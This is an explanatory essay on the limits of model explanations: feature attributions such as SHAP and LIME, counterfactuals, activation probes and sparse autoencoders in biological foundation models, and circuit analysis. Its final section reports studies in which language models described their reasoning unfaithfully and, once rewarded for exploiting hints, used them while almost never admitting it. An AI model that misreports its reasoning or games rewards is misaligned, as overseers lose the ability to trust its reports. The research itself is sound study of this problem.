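The simplest explanation of a score is its gradient, the slope of the score with respect to each input at the patient's own values. If the slope for blood pressure is 0.002, a tiny rise in pressure raises the score by 0.002 per unit. Several popular methods build on this idea. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of slightly altered copies of the case, and LIME fits a small linear model to the scores of such copies. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a straight line from a reference input, such as an all-black image, to the actual input.

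A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it would have approved her loan if she had earned 3,000 euros more. Ideally the method finds the smallest such change *v*:

$$\min_v \|v\|\quad\text{such that}\quad c(x+v)\neq c(x)$$

Here *x* is the applicant's data and *c* is the decision. In practice, the software searches for a nearby case with a different decision and returns one that may not be the nearest.

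SHAP is the best-known feature attribution, a type of explanation that gives each input a share of the credit for one prediction. It adapts a 1953 method for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Let *v(S)* be the model's average score when the inputs in a set *S* keep the patient's values and all the others take values drawn at random from the data. With *d* inputs, which together form the set *N*, the SHAP value of input *j* is

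$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the average score when input *j* is added to the set *S*. If inputs are added one at a time, the fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. A SHAP value is therefore the average effect of adding an input, over all possible orders. The values for one patient add up to the difference between her score and the average score.

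With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets *S*, so most people use an approximation called KernelSHAP, which samples them. The usual version of SHAP draws the random values without regard to the fixed ones, so the model may have to score combinations that never occur, such as a newborn who weighs 80 kilograms.

### Two models with the same explanation

Suppose two warning signs are independent of each other and each is present in half of all patients. Two models turn them into a risk score:

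| Signs present | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Only one | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Neither | 0.9 | 0 |

The four combinations of signs are equally common, so the average score is 0.525 for both models. Consider a patient with both signs. If we fix only one of them, her average score is 0.55 under F and 0.775 under G. There are two orders in which to add the signs, each with a weight of one half, so the SHAP value of either sign is

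$$\text{F: }\tfrac12(0.55-0.525)+\tfrac12(1.0-0.55)=0.2375$$

$$\text{G: }\tfrac12(0.775-0.525)+\tfrac12(1.0-0.775)=0.2375$$

The models give this patient the same score and the same two SHAP values. But at a cut-off of 0.5, F flags patients with neither sign and clears those with one, while G does the opposite.

If treatment removed one sign, the score would fall to 0.1 under F and 0.55 under G. If it removed both, the score would be 0.9 under F and 0 under G. A doctor who reads that each sign contributes about 0.24 might instead expect the score to fall to about 0.76 when one is removed.

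The SHAP values are correct, and they rule out some models. Both can equal 0.2375 only if the two signs count equally and 2*a* + *b* = 1.1, where *a* is the score with one sign and *b* the score with neither. F, G and all the models between them meet both conditions.

Counterfactual explanations would distinguish F from G. The smallest change that clears this patient is removing one sign under F and both signs under G. However, the explanation for F does not show that F would flag her again if she later lost the other sign too.

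If a model has only two yes-or-no inputs, an operator doesn't need an explanation, because running the model on the other three input combinations shows how it responds to every possible input. Explanations are meant for models with too many inputs to test this way, but they can reveal the least about those models.

### What an explanation can rule out

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) develops a general theory of this problem for tabular data. The theory represents what the reader already knows about the model as a class of functions 𝓕, such as all decision trees. Once the reader sees the prediction for a patient, only the functions in 𝓕 that give the same prediction remain possible. Seeing the explanation then rules out any of these that would produce a different explanation.

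The explanation is informative if it narrows down the model's possible predictions for other people. Formally, for some number *n* of other people drawn at random,

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Here *S* is the group of *n* people, and the two terms are the sets of predictions for that group that are possible with and without the explanation. An uninformative explanation rules out none of the sets of predictions that were possible without it.

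This is a weak requirement, because an explanation can meet it by excluding something in only a tiny region around the patient. It also differs from faithfulness, which requires an explanation to correctly describe what the model computes. A method that repeated the score as its explanation would be faithful but uninformative.

Günther and colleagues proved that common explanation methods don't meet the standard when the class of possible models is complex enough, but do when that complexity is limited. Their results also cover anchors, which are rules such as "age over 60 and pressure over 140", each reported with the share of matching cases that get the same decision.

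| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on their slope; all polynomials | Functions with limits on their slope and on how fast it changes; polynomials with limited degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; sums of one such tree per input | Trees with a depth limit |
| Anchor that holds for less than 100% of matching cases | Trees of any depth | Trees with a depth limit |
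| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | Trees of any depth; continuous functions | Trees with a depth limit; functions with a limited slope, if the reader also gets the counterfactual's score |
| Nearest counterfactual | None of the classes above | Trees of any depth; continuous functions |

The proof for gradients can be illustrated by adding ripples to a model whose score rises steadily with blood pressure. The ripples are too small to affect any decision, but they can give the slope at one patient's exact pressure any value, depending on where on a ripple she falls. The slope at one point does constrain the scores nearby if it can change only gradually. Limiting how steep the slope can be isn't enough, because it could still change abruptly just beside her.

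SHAP's failure is more surprising because SHAP uses more than the model's behavior on inputs close to the patient's. Her SHAP values depend on the model's overall average and on its scores for inputs that match hers exactly on at least one feature. When measurements are continuous, other people almost never match her exactly on any feature, so a deep enough tree can put each of those people in a separate tiny region and give them any score without changing her SHAP values.

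The result even covers models that add up a separate curve for each variable, like the readable pneumonia model. For these models, SHAP gives exactly the height of each curve at the patient's value, relative to the curve's average. But if the curve can jump arbitrarily, knowing its height at age 64 doesn't help predict its height at 65. With the pneumonia model, doctors could look at the whole curve instead of its height at a single value.

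Günther and colleagues extended the negative results to any finite number of explanations. An operator who collects 10,000 explanations for such a model still can't rule out any pattern of predictions for a new group of patients.

The theorems assume continuous inputs, so they don't cover the example with two yes-or-no signs, where SHAP did rule out some models. They also concern only what a reader can exclude with certainty. Developers rarely end up with a model that has a special compartment for each patient, so a reader might reasonably treat some of the remaining possibilities as unlikely. But she would then be relying on an assumption about the model that didn't come from the explanation. Günther and colleagues leave it to later work to extend the theory to such judgements of probability.

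### Questions about one input

Readers often have a narrower question, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can fail at this too. Their main theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the score and the average score:

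$$\sum_j\phi_j=f(x)-\mathbb E[f(X)]$$

The second property is linearity. If a model adds up one function per input, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which their supporters usually count as strengths.

Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides whether the score rises with income or falls. Sensitivity is the chance that she recognises a rising score, and specificity is the chance that she recognises a falling one, each for the model on which she does worst. The theorem says that, whatever rule she uses,

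$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, so no rule based on the attribution alone is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The theorem assumes that the input can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and that the reference data include some values outside the range she is asking about. It also assumes a class of models flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. SHAP compares the applicant with people whose values are far from hers, so Bilodeau and colleagues could keep a model fixed near the applicant and change it elsewhere until the attribution took any value they wanted.

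A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often the methods fail on models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each method to infer whether raising or lowering an individual input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets.

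Gradients can do well here because the question concerns small changes around one case, and a gradient measures the effect of such changes. This is compatible with Günther and colleagues' result, since the gradient may hold only in a region so small that it contains no other patient. But Bilodeau and colleagues found no way to know in advance whether a method would work for a particular question without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

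### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

Users often notice a problem when two explanation methods give different reasons for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often encountered these disagreements. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

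Krishna and colleagues then measured how much six explanation methods disagreed. One of their models was a neural network that reproduced COMPAS risk ratings from seven facts about each defendant. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of these facts were negatively correlated for several defendants, meaning that facts near the top of one ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. The methods tended to disagree more when the model was more complex.

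On photographs, how closely the explanation methods agreed depended on how they divided up the image. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole patches, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Practitioners had no good way to choose between conflicting explanations. Krishna and colleagues showed them pairs of conflicting explanations and asked how they would decide between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either gave an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or admitted they didn't know.

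Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that many of these methods compute different quantities, so we shouldn't expect them to agree. Suppose a risk score rises with blood pressure up to 180 and then levels off. For a patient at 200, a gradient of zero and a large SHAP value are both correct. The gradient is zero because a small change in her blood pressure wouldn't change her score, and the SHAP value is large because her blood pressure puts her score well above a typical patient's.

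In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) see an explanation as a summary statistic of a complicated function, much as an average summarises a list of numbers. A statistic is useful only if people know which question it answers, and Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on explanation methods seldom discuss this.

An operator who asks only which inputs matter will get an answer that depends on the explanation method. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) ranked the inputs of a credit-risk model by their overall importance under SHAP and LIME. The two top-ten lists shared eight inputs, but LIME's most important input, whether the applicant owned a home outright, ranked eleventh under SHAP. The lists show roughly which inputs the model uses, but they aren't reliable enough to tell an applicant the main reason she was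 rejected.

### Choosing a harmless explanation

Because explanations depend on many choices, someone who wants a particular explanation can often get it. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (Hwang, Bell and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender who worries that an explanation will show age as the main reason for a rejection. The lender keeps the same model but gives the explanation method age ranges instead of exact ages. An age of 30 may be unusually low in the lender's data, but "under 50" is ordinary, so the method attributes less of the rejection to age.

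Hwang and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts income from US census data. For one person, grouping ages into 12 equal ranges moved age from first to fifth place in the SHAP ranking. In other cases, age moved by up to 20 places. Merging racial categories could reduce the apparent importance of race to almost nothing.

The effect isn't always that large. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, ran a controlled test that also measured how much the explanations vary when nothing has changed. Grouping ages substantially changed the SHAP value for 45% to 94% of people without changing their predicted class. But the ranking of the inputs barely changed, and the top three typically stayed the same. A stable ranking can hide large changes in SHAP values, so before comparing those values, an operator should ask how the developer prepared the inputs.

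A developer can also pick a different model from the Rashomon set of about equally accurate ones. In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) tested how easily someone could search this set for a preferred explanation. On each of 23 datasets, they trained a standard random forest, noted its most important input by average SHAP value, and ran an automated search for more accurate models for an hour. On about a third of the datasets, that input dropped out of the top three in nearly every more accurate model. On another third, it stayed in the top three in every more accurate model the search found.

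The risk was greatest when several inputs carried the same information. On data about heart disease, the search found models that were more accurate than the original but reversed the apparent effect of height. A developer could publish one of these models without knowing that the others existed.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. If two equally good models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, a faithful ranking must change when the developer switches between them. A stable ranking must either leave such pairs unordered or be unfaithful to one of the models.

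Deliberate deception can make explanations even more misleading. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019) presents models that based decisions about real people almost entirely on race or gender but ignored both on the artificial cases that explanation methods create. In the simplest tests, an irrelevant input therefore topped the SHAP ranking for at least 84% of people.

SHAP's use of unrealistic input combinations can also mislead people when nobody is trying to deceive them. Scientists often average the sizes of an input's SHAP values over many cases and discard the input if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) constructs a model with two inputs whose real data all lie on a ring. The model's output depends on the first input, but that input's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring because the model's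 outputs for points off the ring, which never occur in real data, cancel out the effect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found a simple remedy, which is to shuffle each column of the data separately, so that every input keeps its usual values but the combinations are random, and compute the SHAP values on the result. They proved that a small average SHAP value on the shuffled data does justify dropping the input, even when KernelSHAP is a poor approximation. The guarantee covers only what the model uses, so an input that is safe to drop may still matter in the real world.

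### Shortcuts the user does not suspect

An operator in a poorly understood domain might hope that explanations will expose shortcuts nobody has thought to check for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by deliberately building flawed models, using hand and knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They counted a model as flawed if adding the same tag, stripes or blur to other images switched more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if it switched fewer than 10%.

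Explanations worked fairly well when the user knew about a visible signal and supplied images that contained it. Adebayo and colleagues took hand X-rays with the tag and compared the explanations from four attribution methods with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means identical and unrelated images score close to 0. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

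The same methods also raised false alarms. When a sound model ignored the tag, its explanations still tended to highlight it, and their similarity to the ideal explanation of a flawed model ranged from 0.46 to 0.61. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not conclude that the model relied on it.

Someone who doesn't suspect a tag may examine only images without one. On hand X-rays without a tag, three of the four methods gave quite different explanations for the flawed and sound models, with similarities between 0.35 and 0.39. But an operator normally has no sound version of the model for comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc methods may be able to detect unknown shortcuts.

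Adebayo and colleagues also ran an experiment with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed model, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants about possible false signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
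|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, all three kinds of explanation lowered the flawed model's rating from 4 to 3, so people doubted the model more but did not reject it. The training images made them equally doubtful about the sound model. Only participants who had both the warning and the concept scores rejected the flawed model. Concept scores measure how much a prediction depends on an idea the user has chosen, such as stripes, so someone has to suspect that stripes matter before the method can test for them.

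These results come from image models with artificial shortcuts and may not hold for other kinds of data. Still, they suggest that explanations are a poor substitute for knowing which shortcuts to suspect.

### Where explanations help

Explanations are most useful when a false lead does little harm. If an explanation suggests that a model relies on patients' record numbers, its developer can check the code and data for a bug within minutes. Scientists can also use explanations to explore a dataset, as long as they treat the results as ideas to test. Günther and colleagues accept both uses but are concerned about high-stakes decisions, in which people treat an explanation as a reliable account of how the model would behave in other cases.

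Explanations can also help test a specific suspicion. Adebayo and colleagues advise using images that contain the suspected signal and computing the explanation for the class the signal is supposed to indicate. Because explanations can give false alarms, the user should confirm the result by changing the signal and running the model again, as researchers did when they swapped markers between COVID-19 X-rays.

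Running the model many times can replace the explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of a user who wants to know whether ten pixels that might contain a watermark affect the output, specifically whether changing them by 5% would change it by more than 1%. With about 20,000 runs, she would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. At a millisecond per run, this takes 20 seconds. The calculation assumes a limit on how sharply the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together. The method is therefore practical for a specific question about a few inputs, but not for a general search.

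Readers also learn more from an explanation if the developer supplies a limit on the model's complexity. Suppose a counterfactual applicant has a risk score of 0.3, the cut-off is 0.5, and the developer guarantees that the score never changes by more than 0.1 per unit of distance between applicants. Everyone less than two units from the counterfactual applicant must then also be below the cut-off, so the explanation covers a region instead of a single applicant. For gradients, the developer could instead show that the slope stays nearly constant around the case being explained.

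Such a limit is useful only if it is tight. A decision tree with a depth of 3 has at most 8 outputs, so a reader can learn something from a SHAP explanation about even a small group of patients. A tree with a depth of 20 can have more than a million outputs, and the proof then guarantees that the explanation rules something out only for groups of about that many patients. A sum of 100 trees with a depth of 3 can be as complex as a single tree with a depth of 300, so an operator who wants to rely on explanations should ask for the limit on the whole model. Many models that meet a tight limit will be simple enough to read directly.

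## Examining the model's internals and asking it for reasons

Feature attributions and counterfactuals relate a model's output to its inputs. Someone with full access to the model can also study the numbers it computes in between, an approach called mechanistic interpretability. This approach developed mostly around language models, and researchers now apply it to models of proteins, cells and DNA. Some predictors also give written reasons, which anyone can read without special tools. In both cases, the operator needs to know whether the explanation describes what produced the prediction.

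### What each method measures

Each layer of a neural network turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers, called its activations and written *h* below. A large model has thousands of activations per layer, and a single one rarely has a clear meaning.

A probe is a small model, often a logistic regression, trained to predict a known property from another model's activations. If the probe works on new cases, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. Suppose one activation equals a patient's age, another records the patient's sex, and the model's risk score is 0.01 times the first activation. A probe can predict the patient's sex perfectly from the second activation, but changing that activation never changes the score.

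A probe can find only properties that people have already named and labelled. A sparse autoencoder doesn't have this restriction. It is an auxiliary network that re-expresses the activations as many features, of which few are active at once:

$$h\approx b+\sum_k f_k\,d_k$$

Each *d* is a fixed pattern of activations, and *f* is how strongly that pattern is present for the current input. Training rewards reconstructing *h* accurately while keeping nearly every *f* at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature most and try to name what those inputs have in common.

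Naming features is harder in a poorly understood domain. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to scGPT and Geneformer, two foundation models trained on gene activity in single cells. Only 29% to 59% of the features matched known biological annotations. The others could be noise or biology that nobody has described yet.

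Researchers test what a model uses by changing its activations and checking whether the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu et al., 2026) describes a common version, activation patching. Researchers run the model on the original input and on an altered input that lacks the relevant information. In a third run, on one of these inputs, they replace a single component's activations with those from the run on the other input. If the output changes, the difference between the inputs affects the output at least partly through that component.

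When researchers replace neurons' values to test what the neurons do, the result can depend heavily on the replacement values. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how a small language model chose between two possible capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But giving the selected neurons the values they had taken on other questions barely changed the preference, because their activity was nearly the same for every question. The model needed their signal, but there was no sign that it carried information about the particular city.

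| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | The activations contain a named property | Whether the model uses it |
| Sparse autoencoder | The activations contain a recurring pattern | What the pattern means and whether the model uses it |
| Setting activations to zero | The model needs something from them | Whether they carry information about the case at hand |
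| Swapping activations between cases | They carry some of the difference between the cases | Whether other parts could do the same |

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

The best-known attempt to learn about a disease from a model's internals used Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter foundation model from the company Prima Mente. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes how the model was trained on human DNA and methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente adapted the model to detect Alzheimer's disease from the short fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. It used blood from 81 people in an Oxford study, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The trade publication GEN reports a success rate of 89% for early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease, or 97% in combination with protein tests.

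In January 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* described what the model relied on. Goodfire, which develops interpretability tools, first applied probes to the model's last layer. The probes recovered a fragment's methylation and length accurately, but its position in the genome less accurately. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected methylation to drive the predictions.

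They then trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and used gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

The researchers could test this hypothesis without Pleiades. They computed seven measures of fragment length, such as the average and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome. That gave 2,478 candidate inputs for only 81 people, so many could have predicted the diagnosis by luck. To reduce this risk, they selected inputs on 100 resampled versions of the data and kept the 11 chosen at least 90 times. They used these inputs in a logistic regression and tested it on 25 people from a separate group called OPTIMA. These people differed from the first group in age, in how doctors had diagnosed them, and possibly in how laboratories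 had handled their blood.

| Inputs to the simple model | AUROC on the 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The model with all three kinds of input had an AUROC of 0.51 on a Parkinson's dataset, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

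Pleiades led the researchers to a measurement they would not otherwise have prioritised, and that measurement predicted the diagnosis in people from another group. But the test included only 25 people. The interval for fragment length runs from barely better than chance to nearly perfect and overlaps widely with the interval for methylation, so the test doesn't establish that length is the better predictor. The text also gives no score for Pleiades itself on these people, so an operator can't judge how much accuracy they would lose by using the simple model.

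The simple model's success also doesn't confirm that Pleiades uses length in the same way. The nine features came from gradient attribution, which has the same weaknesses as other feature attribution methods. A more direct test would be to remove the length differences from the fragments and run Pleiades on them.

Goodfire cautions that fragment length may track the disease or may correlate with confounders, such as how people collected the data. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* gives some support to the second possibility. It compared 219 clinical samples and found shorter fragments in plasma that laboratories had processed immediately than in archived samples. If one clinic had prepared the patients' blood and another the controls', a difference in length could reflect the clinic rather than the disease. The same study found no significant difference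 when volunteers' blood waited up to 72 hours in tubes designed to preserve it, so the size of the problem depends on the equipment.

In *Long-read sequencing identifies aberrant fragmentation patterns linked to elevated cell-free DNA levels* (2026), Berman, Erdman and colleagues studied blood from cancer patients. They traced an excess of long fragments (1,000 to 4,000 DNA letters) to delays in processing, but concluded that an excess of fragments shorter than 145 letters was not an artefact. This is partly reassuring, because measures of very short fragments were overrepresented among the 11 inputs. However, Berman and colleagues suspect that inflammation or another whole-body response causes the short fragments in cancer, and many illnesses besides Alzheimer's can cause inflammation.

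To guard against differences between laboratories, Goodfire's researchers also ranked each measure across the regions of one person's genome and used the ranks. Ranking would remove the effect of a change that affected all regions equally, but not of one that affected some regions more than others.

The other evidence on fragment length in Alzheimer's is mixed. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* compared 35 patients with 35 controls and found no significant difference in median length (167 letters versus 165). That doesn't contradict Goodfire, because the ranking ignores overall length. The review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer's Disease Genetic Research* describes earlier work that found different fragmentation patterns in patients. Goodfire said that validation in larger groups was under way, but no results seem to have appeared by early December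 2026. Prima Mente is also running a live study of Pleiades at 15 British sites, according to GEN.

Any new blood test also faces stronger competition than it would have two years ago. Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer's* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared four tests since May 2025, including ones that measure the protein pTau217. For a clinic, the useful baseline is therefore one of those tests, and fragment length would have to outperform it or add information to it.

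### Gene regulation that the model does not need

Goodfire's probes and its sparse autoencoder both found fragment length. Researchers have found biological information in models of single cells that is easy to read from the internals but appears to contribute little to the predictions.

scGPT and Geneformer use attention, a mechanism that sets how strongly the model draws on one gene's numbers when it updates another's. The developers of both models proposed reading these attention weights as a map of which genes regulate which others. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, tested this proposal on experiments that had silenced one gene at a time. If attention reflects regulation, a large weight between the silenced gene and another gene should predict that the other one responds.

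| Score used to predict which genes respond | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Geneformer's attention weight | 0.70 |
| Correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.70 |
| How much the second gene's activity varies between cells | 0.88 |

Attention did no better than a plain correlation, which shows only that two genes tend to be active together. One may regulate the other, or a third gene may control both. The best of these scores was the variability of a gene's activity, which doesn't depend on which gene the experimenters silenced. It works because genes with variable activity respond to many kinds of disturbance. When Kendiukhov added attention weights to a model that already had such facts about individual genes, its accuracy didn't improve. In a second type of cell, attention scored 0.75 and correlation 0.66, but variability alone scored 0.87.

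Kendiukhov also ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads, units that each compute their own set of weights, by how well their weights matched a database of known regulatory links. When he switched off the top 50, the AUROC fell from 0.704 to 0.701, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a statistically significant drop.

Both changes are too small to show that the random heads are important. But these predictions clearly don't depend on the heads from which people can best read known regulation. Kendiukhov checked that switching those heads off did alter the model's internal activity. The database is incomplete, so the test can't rule out that other heads capture regulation nobody has recorded.

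The sparse autoencoders produced similar results. Many of their features correspond to known pathways, which are groups of genes that work together. But when researchers examined responses to changes in transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off, only 6.2% of these factors produced a response specific to their known targets.

Examining internals has worked better with protein models. *From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) cites sparse autoencoder features that match binding sites and other established protein structures. It attributes the mixed results to what the models learned, and stresses that interpretability research interprets the model, "not the *world*".

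### An algorithm extracted from scGPT

scGPT does contain something that researchers could take out and use. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT*, looked for a representation of how blood cells develop, in which stem cells turn step by step into red cells, T cells and other types. The resulting algorithm works in three stages.

1. It takes weight matrices directly from scGPT's attention heads and applies them to a cell's gene activity. It then records how the result differs between early, middle and late layers. This stage involves no training.
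2. A small adaptor reduces these differences to ten numbers. Kendiukhov trained it so that the distance between two kinds of cell matches the number of developmental steps between them.
3. A simple readout uses the ten numbers to classify a cell or estimate how far it has developed.

Kendiukhov compared the algorithm with established methods on cells from people whose data had not been used to build it. He measured how well each method's ordering of cells correlated with their known stage of development, ignoring direction because the methods don't identify which end is the start. The extracted algorithm scored 0.44 and the best established method 0.33. The algorithm was also the best at telling two kinds of T cell apart, with an AUROC of 0.87, but older methods did better on some other classifications. Using only one of the 96 attention heads preserved its classification accuracy.

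AI agents found the algorithm through an automated search in which they tried and rejected dozens of other ideas. This increases the risk of a lucky result, although the later tests used new cells. The representation also failed to carry over to a small set of lung data, and the comparison with established methods reused the same 15 people many times.

The adaptor learned from an existing map of blood development, and Kendiukhov judged the results against the same kind of map. An operator in a poorly understood domain would have no such map, and so could not train the adaptor or recognise that the ten numbers described development. The method recovered known biology in a convenient form. Pleiades, by contrast, led its researchers to something they did not expect, but it was still a quantity biologists could name and measure.

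### Two accounts of one model

Even a careful study of the internals may not produce a unique answer. Consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, *A* and *B*, is 1. At least two recipes do this:

$$(A\ \text{or}\ B)\ \text{and not}\ (A\ \text{and}\ B)$$

$$(A\ \text{and not}\ B)\ \text{or}\ (B\ \text{and not}\ A)$$

Different algorithms can agree on every input, so only a network's internals could show which one it follows. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for them to check every circuit, meaning every subset of units and connections that might reproduce the network's behaviour alone. They found 85 that did so perfectly. On average, 536 different sequences of logical steps fitted each circuit's activations, giving more than 45,000 interpretations in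 total. They repeated the search on many other networks, and none had exactly one interpretation.

Real models may be less ambiguous, because the number of accounts fell when a network had to learn several tasks at once. But the problem doesn't disappear in larger models. In a second experiment, Yavuz asked three language models two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. When he copied in the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step alone, the model usually favoured the intermediate answer, France, over Paris. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each produce the switch alone. A researcher who found only one group could have presented it as the place where the model takes the second step.

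An analyst's choices also affect the account. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) used software to search for the circuit that GPT-2 small, an old language model, uses to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". He ran the search with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published tools, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit. He then summarized each circuit in a standard statement of its size and the layers it mostly used.

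Two randomly chosen combinations led to different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common placed it in the late layers. Some of the disagreement was only about circuit size, but when Mahale compared circuits of equal size and considered only the layers, the statements still differed for 27% of pairs. Statements about random circuits differed for 38%, so the searches had found something real, but two competent analysts could easily have reported opposite conclusions.

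Bayat Makou and colleagues interpret such differences more reassuringly, as largely by-products of the search for circuits. They extracted 75 circuits from five language models for copying a word from earlier in a text, using rare words to find some circuits and common words to find others. The circuits looked different, but those found with rare words also worked on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

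Mahale tested whether his circuits also behaved alike and found that they did not. The results probably conflict because Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method fixed and varied the inputs, whereas Mahale varied the method. An operator who commissions an analysis of a model's internals should therefore have it repeated with other reasonable settings and rely only on the conclusions that hold each time.

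Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour can accept several accounts of how it works, as long as each gives correct predictions. Someone who wants to learn how the domain works needs a single account, because accounts that describe different mechanisms would suggest different experiments.

### Reasons in words

Asking a model for its reasons takes much less work than studying its activations. Language models can explain a medical or financial prediction, and many now write out their reasoning before they answer. This text may not describe how the model reached its answer, even when the reasoning comes first, because training mostly rewards text for being correct and convincing.

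In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku gave an explanation of how it added 36 and 59 that didn't match its internal computation. When they traced the computation, they found that one set of features estimated the sum, while another determined that the last digit must be 5. But when they asked the model how it got 95, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

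Researchers can also test a model's stated reasoning without examining its internals. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it, so a faithful account should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. The researchers then trained models in settings where a hint led to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

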